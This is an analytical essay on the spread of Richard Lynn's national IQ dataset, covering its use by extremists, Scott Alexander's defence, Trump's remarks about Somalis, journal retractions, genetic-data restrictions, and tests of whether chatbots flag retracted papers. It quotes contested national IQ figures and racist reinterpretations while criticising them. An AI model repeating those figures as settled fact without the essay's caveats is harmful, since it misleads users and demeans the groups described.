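A second image reportedly appeared on the attacker's profile on the streaming site Twitch. It came from a paper in the journal *Genomics* that plotted people as dots, with genetically similar people closer together. Someone had added a large title presenting the clusters as proof that races are real, which contradicted the paper's interpretation. Other researchers had cited the paper fewer than 100 times in 12 years. 4chan users had posted the altered image more than 1,000 times, and citation counts don't include those posts.

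In *Science Must Not Be Used to Foster White Supremacy*, Stemwedel (2022) argues that the attacker probably collected the papers from message boards and may not have read them. The image of the table fits that explanation. Carlson goes further and calls the schooling study a significant force in empowering extremists. Thousands of posts are evidence that the table was popular, but they don't measure how many people it converted. The attacker may also have adopted his beliefs first and gathered citations afterwards.

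Extremists used science this way long before 4chan. In the late 1970s the National Front, a British neo-fascist party, cited Arthur Jensen and the psychologist Hans Eysenck in its pamphlets. The biologist Steven Rose publicly asked both men to dissociate themselves from the party, and they did. Carlson considers such statements ineffective because scientists reject the misuse of their work and then carry on as before.

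*On Nazis who read genetics*, a Substack essay, argues that calling genetic comparisons between populations impossible, when they are actually difficult and politically unwelcome, damages trust in science and strengthens extremists. Scientists should describe the difficulty accurately. But openness didn't prevent the 4chan table, whose makers used data the researchers had published.

### The Human Diversity Foundation

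Other promoters of race science have money and a more respectable style. The Human Diversity Foundation, the Pioneer Fund's successor, is behind the online magazine Aporia. Scientific American describes an October 2024 Guardian investigation into a network that promoted race science worldwide with years of funding from Silicon Valley.

Aporia published Noah Carl's defence of Lynn's national IQ estimates. In January 2025 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog has many readers in AI research, linked to that article in an essay and credited Emil Kirkegaard with one of the essay's main arguments. A reader who found Aporia, Kirkegaard and Alexander in agreement would not have found three independent assessments, because Alexander had cited the other two.

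### Scott Alexander's defence of low scores

Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay responds to two common reactions to Lynn's estimate that Malawi's average IQ is 60. Some people say the figure must be racist. Others say it must be wrong, because Malawians obviously function better than people with intellectual disabilities.

His answer to the first begins with the United States, where White people average about 100 on IQ tests and Black people about 85. If genes explained the whole gap, Africans should score almost as high as Black Americans. Roughly 20% of Black Americans' ancestry is European, so a purely genetic account would predict an African average, x, of about 81:

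0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × x = 85

Lynn's figure for Malawi is about 20 points lower than that. Alexander attributes the shortfall to hunger, parasites and poor schools, and finds this hopeful because aid could raise the scores.

This is a good argument against a purely genetic explanation, but Alexander says that practically nobody holds that view. It doesn't show what causes the American gap. He also claims that if Malawi's true average were in the 80s, the environmental explanation would fail. That doesn't follow, because Black Americans and Malawians face different disadvantages, which could lower their scores by similar amounts.

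Alexander responds to the second reaction by saying that most people picture someone with Down's syndrome or severe autism when they think of a very low IQ. These conditions also affect speech, movement or behaviour. He argues that a person with an IQ of 60 and no such condition can seem ordinary and do simple jobs.

Alexander published many of his readers' strong objections in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Lynn And IQ*. A commenter called Calvin, who has experience with intellectually disabled people, said that their difficulties in communicating come mostly from impaired thinking, and that an IQ of 60 is a serious handicap. Alexander replied with legal cases in which defendants had hidden their disability for years, including one who had worked as a railway switcher, but he admitted that defence lawyers have a reason to exaggerate their clients' disabilities.

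Lyman Stone, who also criticised Cremieux's defence of the dataset, objected that many Malawians are subsistence farmers who make precise decisions about seeds and fertiliser. He doesn't believe people with an IQ of 60 could manage this. Alexander replied that most Westerners once had extremely low IQs by today's norms, and they farmed too. Stone also raised the implications for people below the average. With an average of 60 and the usual spread of scores, about 16% of Malawians would be below 45 and about 2% below 30. Alexander said this point gave him the most pause.

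Another commenter had lived for 18 months in a country with a listed IQ of about 70. Most of the commenter's neighbours had never attended school, and one older woman needed help to make out the parts of a body in a black-and-white photograph. To the commenter, the neighbours seemed no less intelligent than people in the United States. One person's impression can't establish a country's average ability, but this account illustrates how people could struggle with a puzzle made of printed shapes for reasons other than low intelligence.

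Alexander conceded that he should have said more about schooling. He guessed that 50% of the mismatch between Malawians' scores and their evident competence comes from people misunderstanding what a low IQ looks like, 40% from IQ losing its usual meaning among people with little education, and 10% from bad data or crudely biased tests. He considers the dispute over Lynn's methods mostly historical because school tests show a similar pattern.

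By the end of this exchange, Alexander was defending the scores as a record of how people perform on tests while accepting that they are a poor guide to what Malawians can do in daily life. This position is close to Rebecca Sear's objection that the scores aren't comparable across cultures. It is also a much weaker claim than most readers would take from the statement that Malawi has an average IQ of 60.

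The philosopher David Thorstad criticises Alexander's history of engaging with "human biodiversity", supporters' name for ideas that critics call race science. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader complained that Thorstad lists unacceptable opinions without showing that they are false. Another showed that Thorstad had quoted a joke about Mark Zuckerberg but left out the sentence that made its meaning clear. Others replied that Alexander has never disowned a leaked email on the subject, and that he gives "moderate probability" to some of these views in a later book review.

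Alexander's record is relevant to how far readers should trust his selection of evidence, but it can't settle whether Malawi's scores are accurate. His readers' objections about farming and schooling are more useful for judging the scores.

### Trump's remarks about Somalis

On 21 January 2026, President Donald Trump told the World Economic Forum in Davos that Somalis had "turned out to be higher-IQ than we thought". He was referring to a fraud scandal in Minnesota involving dozens of Somali residents, and added that he always says "these are low-IQ people". Felton and Wootson asked the White House what he had meant, and a spokeswoman defended the remarks without answering directly (*Trump brings his attacks on Somalis onto the world stage at Davos*, 2026).

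Trump gave no number and named no source in his reported remarks about Somalis, so it is unclear whether he was drawing on the national IQ dataset. The dataset lists Somalia at 67.7, which matches his description, and the table has circulated widely online. But he has also used "low IQ" for years as an insult for political opponents, such as the congresswoman Maxine Waters, and he could easily have said the same about Somalis if Lynn had never published anything.

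Google's answer about Sierra Leone is easier to trace than Trump's remarks, because few sources other than Lynn's table would produce exactly 45.07. Comparable evidence about Trump would be a speech in which he used 67.7, a briefing note that cited the table, or an aide's account of where he got the idea. Without such evidence, we can say only that the dataset may have influenced his remarks.

The remarks are not evidence about Somalis' intelligence either, because a fraud case involving dozens of people cannot show whether a whole community's average intelligence is high or low.

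Their effects are harder to judge. Some Somali Americans said that Trump's attacks had led to harassment and bomb threats. Andre Perry of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Felton and Wootson that such comments foreshadow policy. A week earlier, the administration had announced an indefinite halt to visa processing for 75 countries, nearly half of them African or mostly Black Caribbean nations. Officials said they aimed to limit applicants likely to rely on government benefits. The timing fits Perry's warning but doesn't show that beliefs about IQ shaped the decision.

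## Do retractions, data restrictions and changes to AI systems stop the spread?

Journals have retracted at least three papers that used the national IQ dataset, but anyone can still download the dataset. None of the three papers argued that races differ innately in intelligence.

| Claim | Journal | Published | Retraction | Who asked for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As religious belief declines, homicide rises, but only in countries with low average IQs | *Psychological Science* | January 2020 | June 2020 | The researchers themselves |
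| Infectious disease helps explain why average IQs differ between countries | *Proceedings of the Royal Society B* | 2010 | Early 2024 | Rebecca Sear |
| Gender inequality has electromagnetic causes | *Cross-Cultural Research* | 2023 | November 2025 | Rebecca Sear |

### What was wrong with the papers

The paper on religion had the clearest error. Cory Clark and four colleagues had compared religious belief with homicide rates in up to 176 countries. They asked for a retraction after readers raised concerns about the data, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Retraction of Clark et al. (2020) and Editorial by Editor-in-Chief Patricia Bauer*. Bauer, the journal's editor, gives their reasons in *Retraction of “Declines in Religiosity Predict Increases in Violent Crime”* (2020). Clark's team had come to doubt Lynn's samples and had found that many countries supplied no homicide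 figures. The compilers had estimated those countries' rates from other variables.

Estimates like these can create a pattern that doesn't exist. Suppose the compilers estimated a country's missing homicide rate from its poverty. The estimates would then correlate with anything else that goes with poverty, including low IQ figures in Lynn's table, regardless of how many murders there had been. Clark's team had argued that noise in the IQ data would tend to hide the effect they sought. That is usually true of random errors, but not of errors that correlate with the variables under study. When Clark's team removed the estimated homicide rates, the effect disappeared.

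The paper had been peer reviewed with some care. Retraction Watch's *Editors in chief past and present apologize for publishing article* (2020) quotes Stephen Lindsay, the editor at the time, as saying that four qualified reviewers had each read it twice. Three recommended publishing it, and the fourth objected to using homicide as a measure of violence. None mentioned race, and Lindsay admitted that he hadn't thought of it either. He regretted not checking the measures more closely and said he would have taken more care if he had seen the racial implications.

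The *Proceedings B* retraction is harder to judge. Christopher Eppig and colleagues found correlations of −0.76 to −0.82 between a country's average IQ and its burden of infectious disease. They proposed that a child's body struggles to build a brain and fight infections at the same time. Retraction Watch's *Do some IQ data need a ‘public health warning?’* reports that the editors heard criticism of the dataset in July 2023, found it convincing and asked the researchers to respond. Eppig's team acknowledged at least some of the flaws but stood by their conclusions.

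The editors attributed the retraction to problems in the data. They also said they had considered the potential harm of a dataset that seems to portray people in some regions as below normal intelligence. Mentioning potential harm made the decision easier to attack. One commenter asked whether the data or the topic was the real problem, and wanted the editors to publish their analysis.

The link between disease and test scores may still be real. Christopher Hassall and Thomas Sherratt repeated Eppig's analysis in 2011 with better statistics. They told Retraction Watch that they reached the same conclusions when they replaced Lynn's figures with PISA scores. Poor countries have more disease and weaker schools, so the correlation doesn't show that disease lowers scores. The disease explanation remains contested, even though the best-known paper supporting it has been retracted.

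Sear wrote to 18 journals and told Retraction Watch that, apart from the two retractions, editors and publishers mostly ignored her or brushed her off. Even if all three retracted papers were on her list of 174, 171 would remain. One of her two successes, the paper on gender inequality, had been cited only twice.

### Elsevier's review

Elsevier faces a much larger decision because its journals carry more than 100 of Lynn's papers, including several versions of the national IQ dataset. In *Journals that published Richard Lynn’s racist ‘research’ articles should retract them* (2024), Samorodnitsky, Bird and five colleagues, including Sear, called on publishers to act. They describe a London dinner at which contributors to a 2012 special issue of an Elsevier journal gave Lynn a ceremonial sword and honoured his contributions to eugenics. The dinner is a good reason to check his work carefully,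 but a journal needs evidence of something wrong with a paper to retract it.

In December 2024 the Guardian reported that Elsevier was reviewing the papers. An Elsevier spokesperson told Retraction Watch in November 2025 that the company had invited prominent scientists to help gather "a consensus on the flaws" in the dataset and that this work was nearly complete. Elsevier doesn't appear to have announced a result in the year since. The spokesperson's wording suggests that the company already accepts that the dataset has flaws and is deciding what to do about them.

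Even if Elsevier retracted all of Lynn's papers, the table would remain available. The 2012 version that Clark's team used comes from a book published by Lynn's own institute, so no journal can retract it.

### Citations after a retraction

Researchers often keep citing a paper after its retraction. In a 2021 study of biomedicine, Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider examined 13,252 passages that cited already retracted papers. Only 5.4% acknowledged the retraction. Old retracted papers gradually dropped out of use, but that can happen to any old paper.

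A retraction notice in a journal doesn't automatically reach reprints of a paper or articles about it. Eppig's paper, *Parasite Prevalence and the Worldwide Distribution of Cognitive Ability*, is reprinted in a book on tropical diseases that the NIH hosts online. Eppig also described the findings in Scientific American, and the Washington Post covered them.

People can also cite related papers in place of a retracted one. Sherratt worried that, with Eppig's paper retracted, people would cite his and Hassall's instead. Hassall said that some researchers already cited their paper for the link between IQ and disease, although he and Sherratt had written it to demonstrate a statistical method.

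Published criticism also has some effect. Clark, who had asked for her own paper's retraction three years earlier, co-wrote a study that found failed replications modestly reduce a psychology paper's citations. Hsiao and Schneider measured something different, so the two studies don't show whether retraction or criticism works better.

### Retraction or rebuttal?

Sear wants journals to retract every paper that uses the dataset. She argues that each one makes the next easier to publish, because a researcher can cite it as proof that the data are acceptable. Clark's team shared this concern and told the journal that leaving their paper in place could prolong the use of Lynn's figures. The paper had defended those figures partly by citing an article by Lynn and Meisenberg, as well as other studies that had used such data.

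This is a strong argument against papers whose conclusions depend on the weakest figures, but a weaker one against papers that would reach the same result with school tests or that use the dataset only as an example. Hassall didn't want to retract his paper, because its statistical method is sound whatever the data. He and Sherratt preferred a warning that every reader would see. The warning would keep the useful part of the paper and make the paper harder to cite as support for the IQ figures.

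Opponents of retraction fear that journals will retract papers because they dislike the conclusions. A relevant case from another subject is a 2020 paper in *Nature Communications*, in which three researchers in Abu Dhabi reported that women in science do better with male mentors and suggested that policies encouraging women to mentor women might hold them back. The journal announced an investigation two days after publication and retracted the paper about a month later, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature Communications retracts much-criticized paper on mentorship* (2020).

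Before *Nature Communications* had decided whether to retract the paper, Quillette's *Retracting a Controversial Paper Won't Help Female Scientists* (2020) argued against retraction because the results fitted earlier research. But three outside experts found that the paper's research team had not validated its measure of mentorship. The team had studied junior and senior scientists who wrote papers together, and co-authors are not always mentor and pupil. The researchers agreed to the retraction but maintained that their findings about co-authorship were still valid. In an editorial quoted in WeRepSTEM's *Nature Communications retracts highly-criticized mentorship paper*, the journal said that discomfort with a paper's conclusions should never be enough for a retraction.

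*Nature Human Behaviour*, another journal from the same publisher, has given potential harm a bigger role in editorial decisions. In August 2022 it issued guidance allowing its editors to reject a paper, or ask for changes, if the paper could undermine the dignity or rights of a group. The editors argued that research ethics, which protects people who take part in studies, should also protect the people studies describe. The psychologist Steven Pinker accused the journal of enforcing a political creed.

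The two sides disagree mainly about whether an editor should consider harm separately from error. Both sides can check an alleged error, as Clark's team did when they removed the estimated homicide rates. Harm is harder to check because it depends on a prediction about how readers will use a paper. But editors can consider harm without rejecting a conclusion if they follow the principle of inductive risk and demand better evidence for claims that could do more damage. In expressing his regrets, Lindsay similarly said that noticing the racial implications would have made him examine the measures more carefully.

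Rebuttal also has a practical weakness because journals have to agree to publish it. The psychologist Heiner Rindermann complains about this in mindimage's *The unfortunate appointment process for the editorship of the journal Intelligence*. An article in another Elsevier journal had linked intelligence research with eugenics and, he says, attributed a view to him that he doesn't hold. The journal's editor, Samuel Greiff, rejected his reply.

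In January 2025 Elsevier made Greiff one of two new editors of *Intelligence*, which had published some of Lynn's work. Rindermann says in a post that the company ignored both the retiring editor and the field's professional society, and that most of the editorial board then resigned. Many of them joined a new journal, *Intelligence & Cognitive Abilities*. Rindermann isn't neutral, because he co-wrote one version of the national IQ estimates, and his post doesn't include Elsevier's side. Greiff also had relevant experience, because he had already been a co-editor of *Intelligence*.

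The resignations show a limit of stricter editing. Researchers who think a journal has turned against them can start another, where their papers may get less criticism from people outside their circle.

### An article removed in New Zealand

In June 2026 a New Zealand journal deleted Arna Mitchell's *He Wero Ano* (2025) without publishing a retraction notice. Mitchell, a clinical psychologist of Māori descent, had criticised draft rules for her profession in the article. One draft described Māori as a collectivist culture and said that psychologists might sometimes share a client's information with the community if doing so brought more support. Mitchell objected that this treated all Māori as alike and gave them weaker privacy than other clients. She wrote that, in her experience, the overwhelming majority of Māori value confidentiality as much as anyone else.

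In this dispute, Mitchell rejected the claimed group difference, but neither side had strong evidence about it. The draft rules, as she quotes them, simply state that Māori are collectivist, and she relied on her own clinical and personal experience. A survey of Māori clients would have been more informative.

The Journal of the New Zealand College of Clinical Psychologists published the article in August 2025 after sending it to reviewers. The editors defended open debate in the same issue. They soon published a correction that listed several factual inaccuracies, including one about the regulator's obligations under the country's founding treaty. Another journal published two critical responses in December.

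Up to that point, the journal had done what opponents of retraction recommend. On 18 June 2026, the editors told Mitchell that the college's council had decided to take the article down. According to Retraction Watch, their email said that keeping it "could perpetuate harm to Māori" and that debate had to be consistent with the college's values. Mitchell says nobody has shown her which of her ideas are wrong.

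The college says in its defence that the journal is not an independent, indexed academic journal. This is hard to reconcile with the journal's use of peer review and with its correction, which cited the guidelines of the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE). Those guidelines reserve removal for rare cases, such as a breach of privacy, a court order or a serious risk to health, and call for a public notice explaining the reason. The New Zealand Initiative's *Second-class confidentiality* argues that proven plagiarism or falsified data would justify a retraction, but that offending powerful interests does not. Serious honest errors can also justify one, as with Clark's paper. But the journal had already corrected the errors it found in Mitchell's article, and it named no new ones.

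The removal probably did little to stop the article spreading. It had more than 9,000 views on the online archive Zenodo by late July 2026, when it disappeared from there too. Several psychologists quit the college in protest, the biologist Richard Dawkins condemned the decision on X, and Mitchell is looking for another publisher. The removal also makes it harder for readers of the two critical responses to check whether those responses describe her argument fairly.

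### Restricting genetic data

Data restrictions act earlier than retractions because they limit who can do the research. After the New York Times revealed how Pesta's group had used children's DNA, the Petrie-Flom Center's *It’s Time to Safeguard Genomic Data* proposed stricter rules for the NIH and private holders of genetic data. Consent forms would explain possible future uses and the remaining risk of misuse. Data holders would vet users, compare each request with the original consent, run audits and make copying harder. Children's data would get the strictest protection.

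The article compares the case with that of the Havasupai, a Native American tribe whose members gave DNA for diabetes research in the early 1990s. Scientists later used the DNA for studies that the tribe considered taboo. Removing names would not have prevented this harm, because the research affected the whole tribe. American rules can class DNA collection as minimal risk, because taking a sample is no riskier than a routine medical examination. The article recommends ending this classification, because the risk comes from how researchers later use the DNA.

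Some of these proposals would not have stopped Pesta. The NIH already required applicants to state a purpose, and he misled the agency about his. Audits would have had a better chance, since anyone could have compared the group's public paper with his requests. A system that let researchers analyse the data on the agency's computers without downloading them would also have had a better chance. The NIH could also refuse new requests from anyone it is investigating, which it failed to do with Pesta. This would put almost no burden on honest researchers.

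Other restrictions have greater drawbacks. Ending the minimal-risk category for DNA would mean more paperwork for a study of childhood cancer as well as one on race and IQ. In 2022 the behaviour geneticist James Lee complained in City Journal that the NIH had denied scientists some of its data for research on intelligence and education because it considered such research stigmatising. Lee had worked on the study of schooling that 4chan users later turned into a racist table. His complaint is one scientist's account, but it illustrates how a rule aimed at a topic can restrict people who have misled nobody. On the other side, the Petrie-Flom article argues that families will stop volunteering if they can't trust researchers with their children's DNA. It doesn't estimate the size of either harm.

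Restricting data can also protect bad claims from criticism, because critics of the national IQ dataset and the newborn study needed access to the underlying records. Strict access rules make sense for children's DNA, which families gave for a particular purpose, but a published table of national averages needs to stay open so critics can check it.

Access rules can't recover data that someone has already copied. The NIH's ban on Pesta, for example, didn't recover the files that Fuerst apparently kept. Tighter rules also wouldn't have prevented the 4chan table, because its makers used published results.

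### Do chatbots notice retractions?

Language models that rely only on their training rarely recognise a retracted paper. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three downloadable models the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed retracted papers. Journals had retracted them all before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The models wrongly described between 82% and 88% of the papers as not retracted. When they did identify a retraction, their explanation was usually wrong.

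Using a second model would have helped little. OpenAI's GPT OSS recognised 22 of the 25 papers that Google's Gemma 3 recognised. All three models missed the same 125 papers, whereas about 98 shared misses would be expected if their errors had been independent.

When given only the title and abstract of a sound paper, the models wrongly flagged it in about 0.06% of answers. Most papers are sound, so even this low rate can produce more wrong flags than correct ones. Suppose journals have retracted 20 of 10,000 papers. At Thelwall's rates, a model would correctly flag two to four of the 20 and wrongly flag about six others.

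Chatbots may also be more likely to wrongly label a paper as retracted if its author has had other papers retracted. In a test described in Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references. The list included 50 retracted papers and 50 sound ones by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with a record number of retractions. On average, the chatbots spotted fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's sound papers, but only about 4.5% of those by other people called J. Boldt. A chatbot that treated Lynn the same way might tell users that some of his papers were retracted when they were not, which would give his defenders a fair complaint.

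People who ask a chatbot for a summary don't usually ask about retractions, so it matters whether the chatbot mentions them anyway. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT assess the quality of 217 papers that were retracted or had other known problems, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned the retraction or any other relevant error. According to the University of Sheffield's *New research suggests ChatGPT ignores article retractions and errors*, 190 of the papers got relatively high scores.

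Systems that can search the web do better. Hammer (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. Each tool had to give an overview of the topic, list relevant articles, summarise the retracted paper, say whether it was retracted and explain why:

| Tool | Papers with all five answers right (of 15) | Papers that appeared in a topic overview without a warning (of 15) |
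|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The three lowest-scoring tools are the ones marketed for research. Hammer suggests that they rely on databases of papers that their makers don't update often enough. A tool got no credit for calling a paper "heavily criticized" without saying that it was retracted. That standard may be too strict if a reader only wants to know whether to trust the paper.

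Companies have since replaced many of these models, and nobody seems to have published the same tests on models released in late 2026. A current model that searches the web before answering could do much better.

### Passing the warning along

The best evidence for a remedy comes from Consensus. In June 2025 reporters asked it questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging, and it cited 18 of them without a warning. The company then added data on retractions from publishers, Retraction Watch and other sources. In August it cited only five of the 21, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025). A test on new papers would have been more convincing, because the company could have learned from the first test which papers to look for.

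Aaron Tay, a librarian in Singapore, found out why such warnings get lost. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, he tested AI research tools on the *Nature Communications* paper about mentors and on a little-known paper retracted in 2021. Ai2 Scholar QA flagged the retraction of the famous paper but not the obscure one, probably because it drew on other articles that discussed the first retraction. Undermind did the reverse, mentioning a retraction only when its database had the word "RETRACTED" in the paper's title.

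Some tools left out retraction warnings that were available to them. Scite's ordinary search marked the mentorship paper as retracted, but its AI assistant summarised the paper without saying so. When Tay uploaded a PDF with "RETRACTED" printed across every page, ChatGPT and Gemini also summarised it without a warning. A language model can therefore omit a warning that a search tool has found, though two papers are too few to show how often this happens.

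Tay recommends leaving out retracted papers by default, as Scopus AI does. If a user needs one, ordinary software rather than the language model should attach a retraction warning, so that the model can't omit it. These measures would miss any retraction missing from the list they rely on. Ivan Oransky, who co-founded Retraction Watch, doesn't call its database comprehensive, because people have to check the entries by hand. Publishers also label problems inconsistently, using terms such as "correction" and "expression of concern" for many different faults.

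For the national IQ dataset, even a perfect retraction filter would change little, because it would not remove almost any of the papers on Sear's list. Oransky and other experts suggest giving the model the criticism along with the paper, which would be more useful here. A system that retrieved one of Lynn's papers on Africa could also retrieve the re-analysis by Wicherts and colleagues. That would require a record of which criticism applies to which dataset, since a critic of Lynn's samples won't have named every economics paper that uses them.

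*Dead Science Walking* proposes two further changes for AI systems that do research. Evaluators would score the systems on how they handle retracted work, and developers would disclose what is in their training data. The paper doesn't test either proposal. Disclosure would let outsiders count how many copies of Lynn's table a model was trained on, but it wouldn't correct the model's answers by itself.

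### Training text, rankings and labels

Filtering the training corpus could work in principle, since the models that Churina and colleagues tested repeated false facts much less often when fewer of their training texts were false. But it is hard to choose what to remove. A developer who deleted every page containing 45.07 would also delete the articles that explain what is wrong with that figure. Deleting the retracted papers would remove only three of the studies that use the dataset. Filtering also wouldn't stop AI search from retrieving the deleted pages from the web. The bushfire experiment suggests that adding good explanations to the corpus is more promising.

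Search companies can change their rankings much faster than a developer can retrain a model. Such a change may explain why AI Overviews cited Grokipedia much less by April 2026. But demoting extremist sites or favouring academic ones would not remove the IQ figures, because academic papers repeat them too. A better ranking system would count all the pages that copy one table as a single source, so repetition would not look like agreement. This would require tracing where each page got its numbers, and many pages don't cite a source.

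The simplest remedy is to show the sample and date beside each figure, which doesn't require judging anyone's motives. Ordinary software could attach Becker's notes on each sample to the figure, much as Tay suggests for retractions. A user who searched for Sierra Leone's IQ would then see how small and old the sample was.

The closest evidence comes from Li and Aral, who found that highlighting the uncertain parts of AI search answers lowered trust only slightly. Their highlighting didn't tell readers why the answer was uncertain, and a concrete fact about the sample might lower trust more.

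The label would have to include the number of people tested and a description of who they were. Somalia's sample would look reassuringly large to a reader who didn't know it came from refugee camps.
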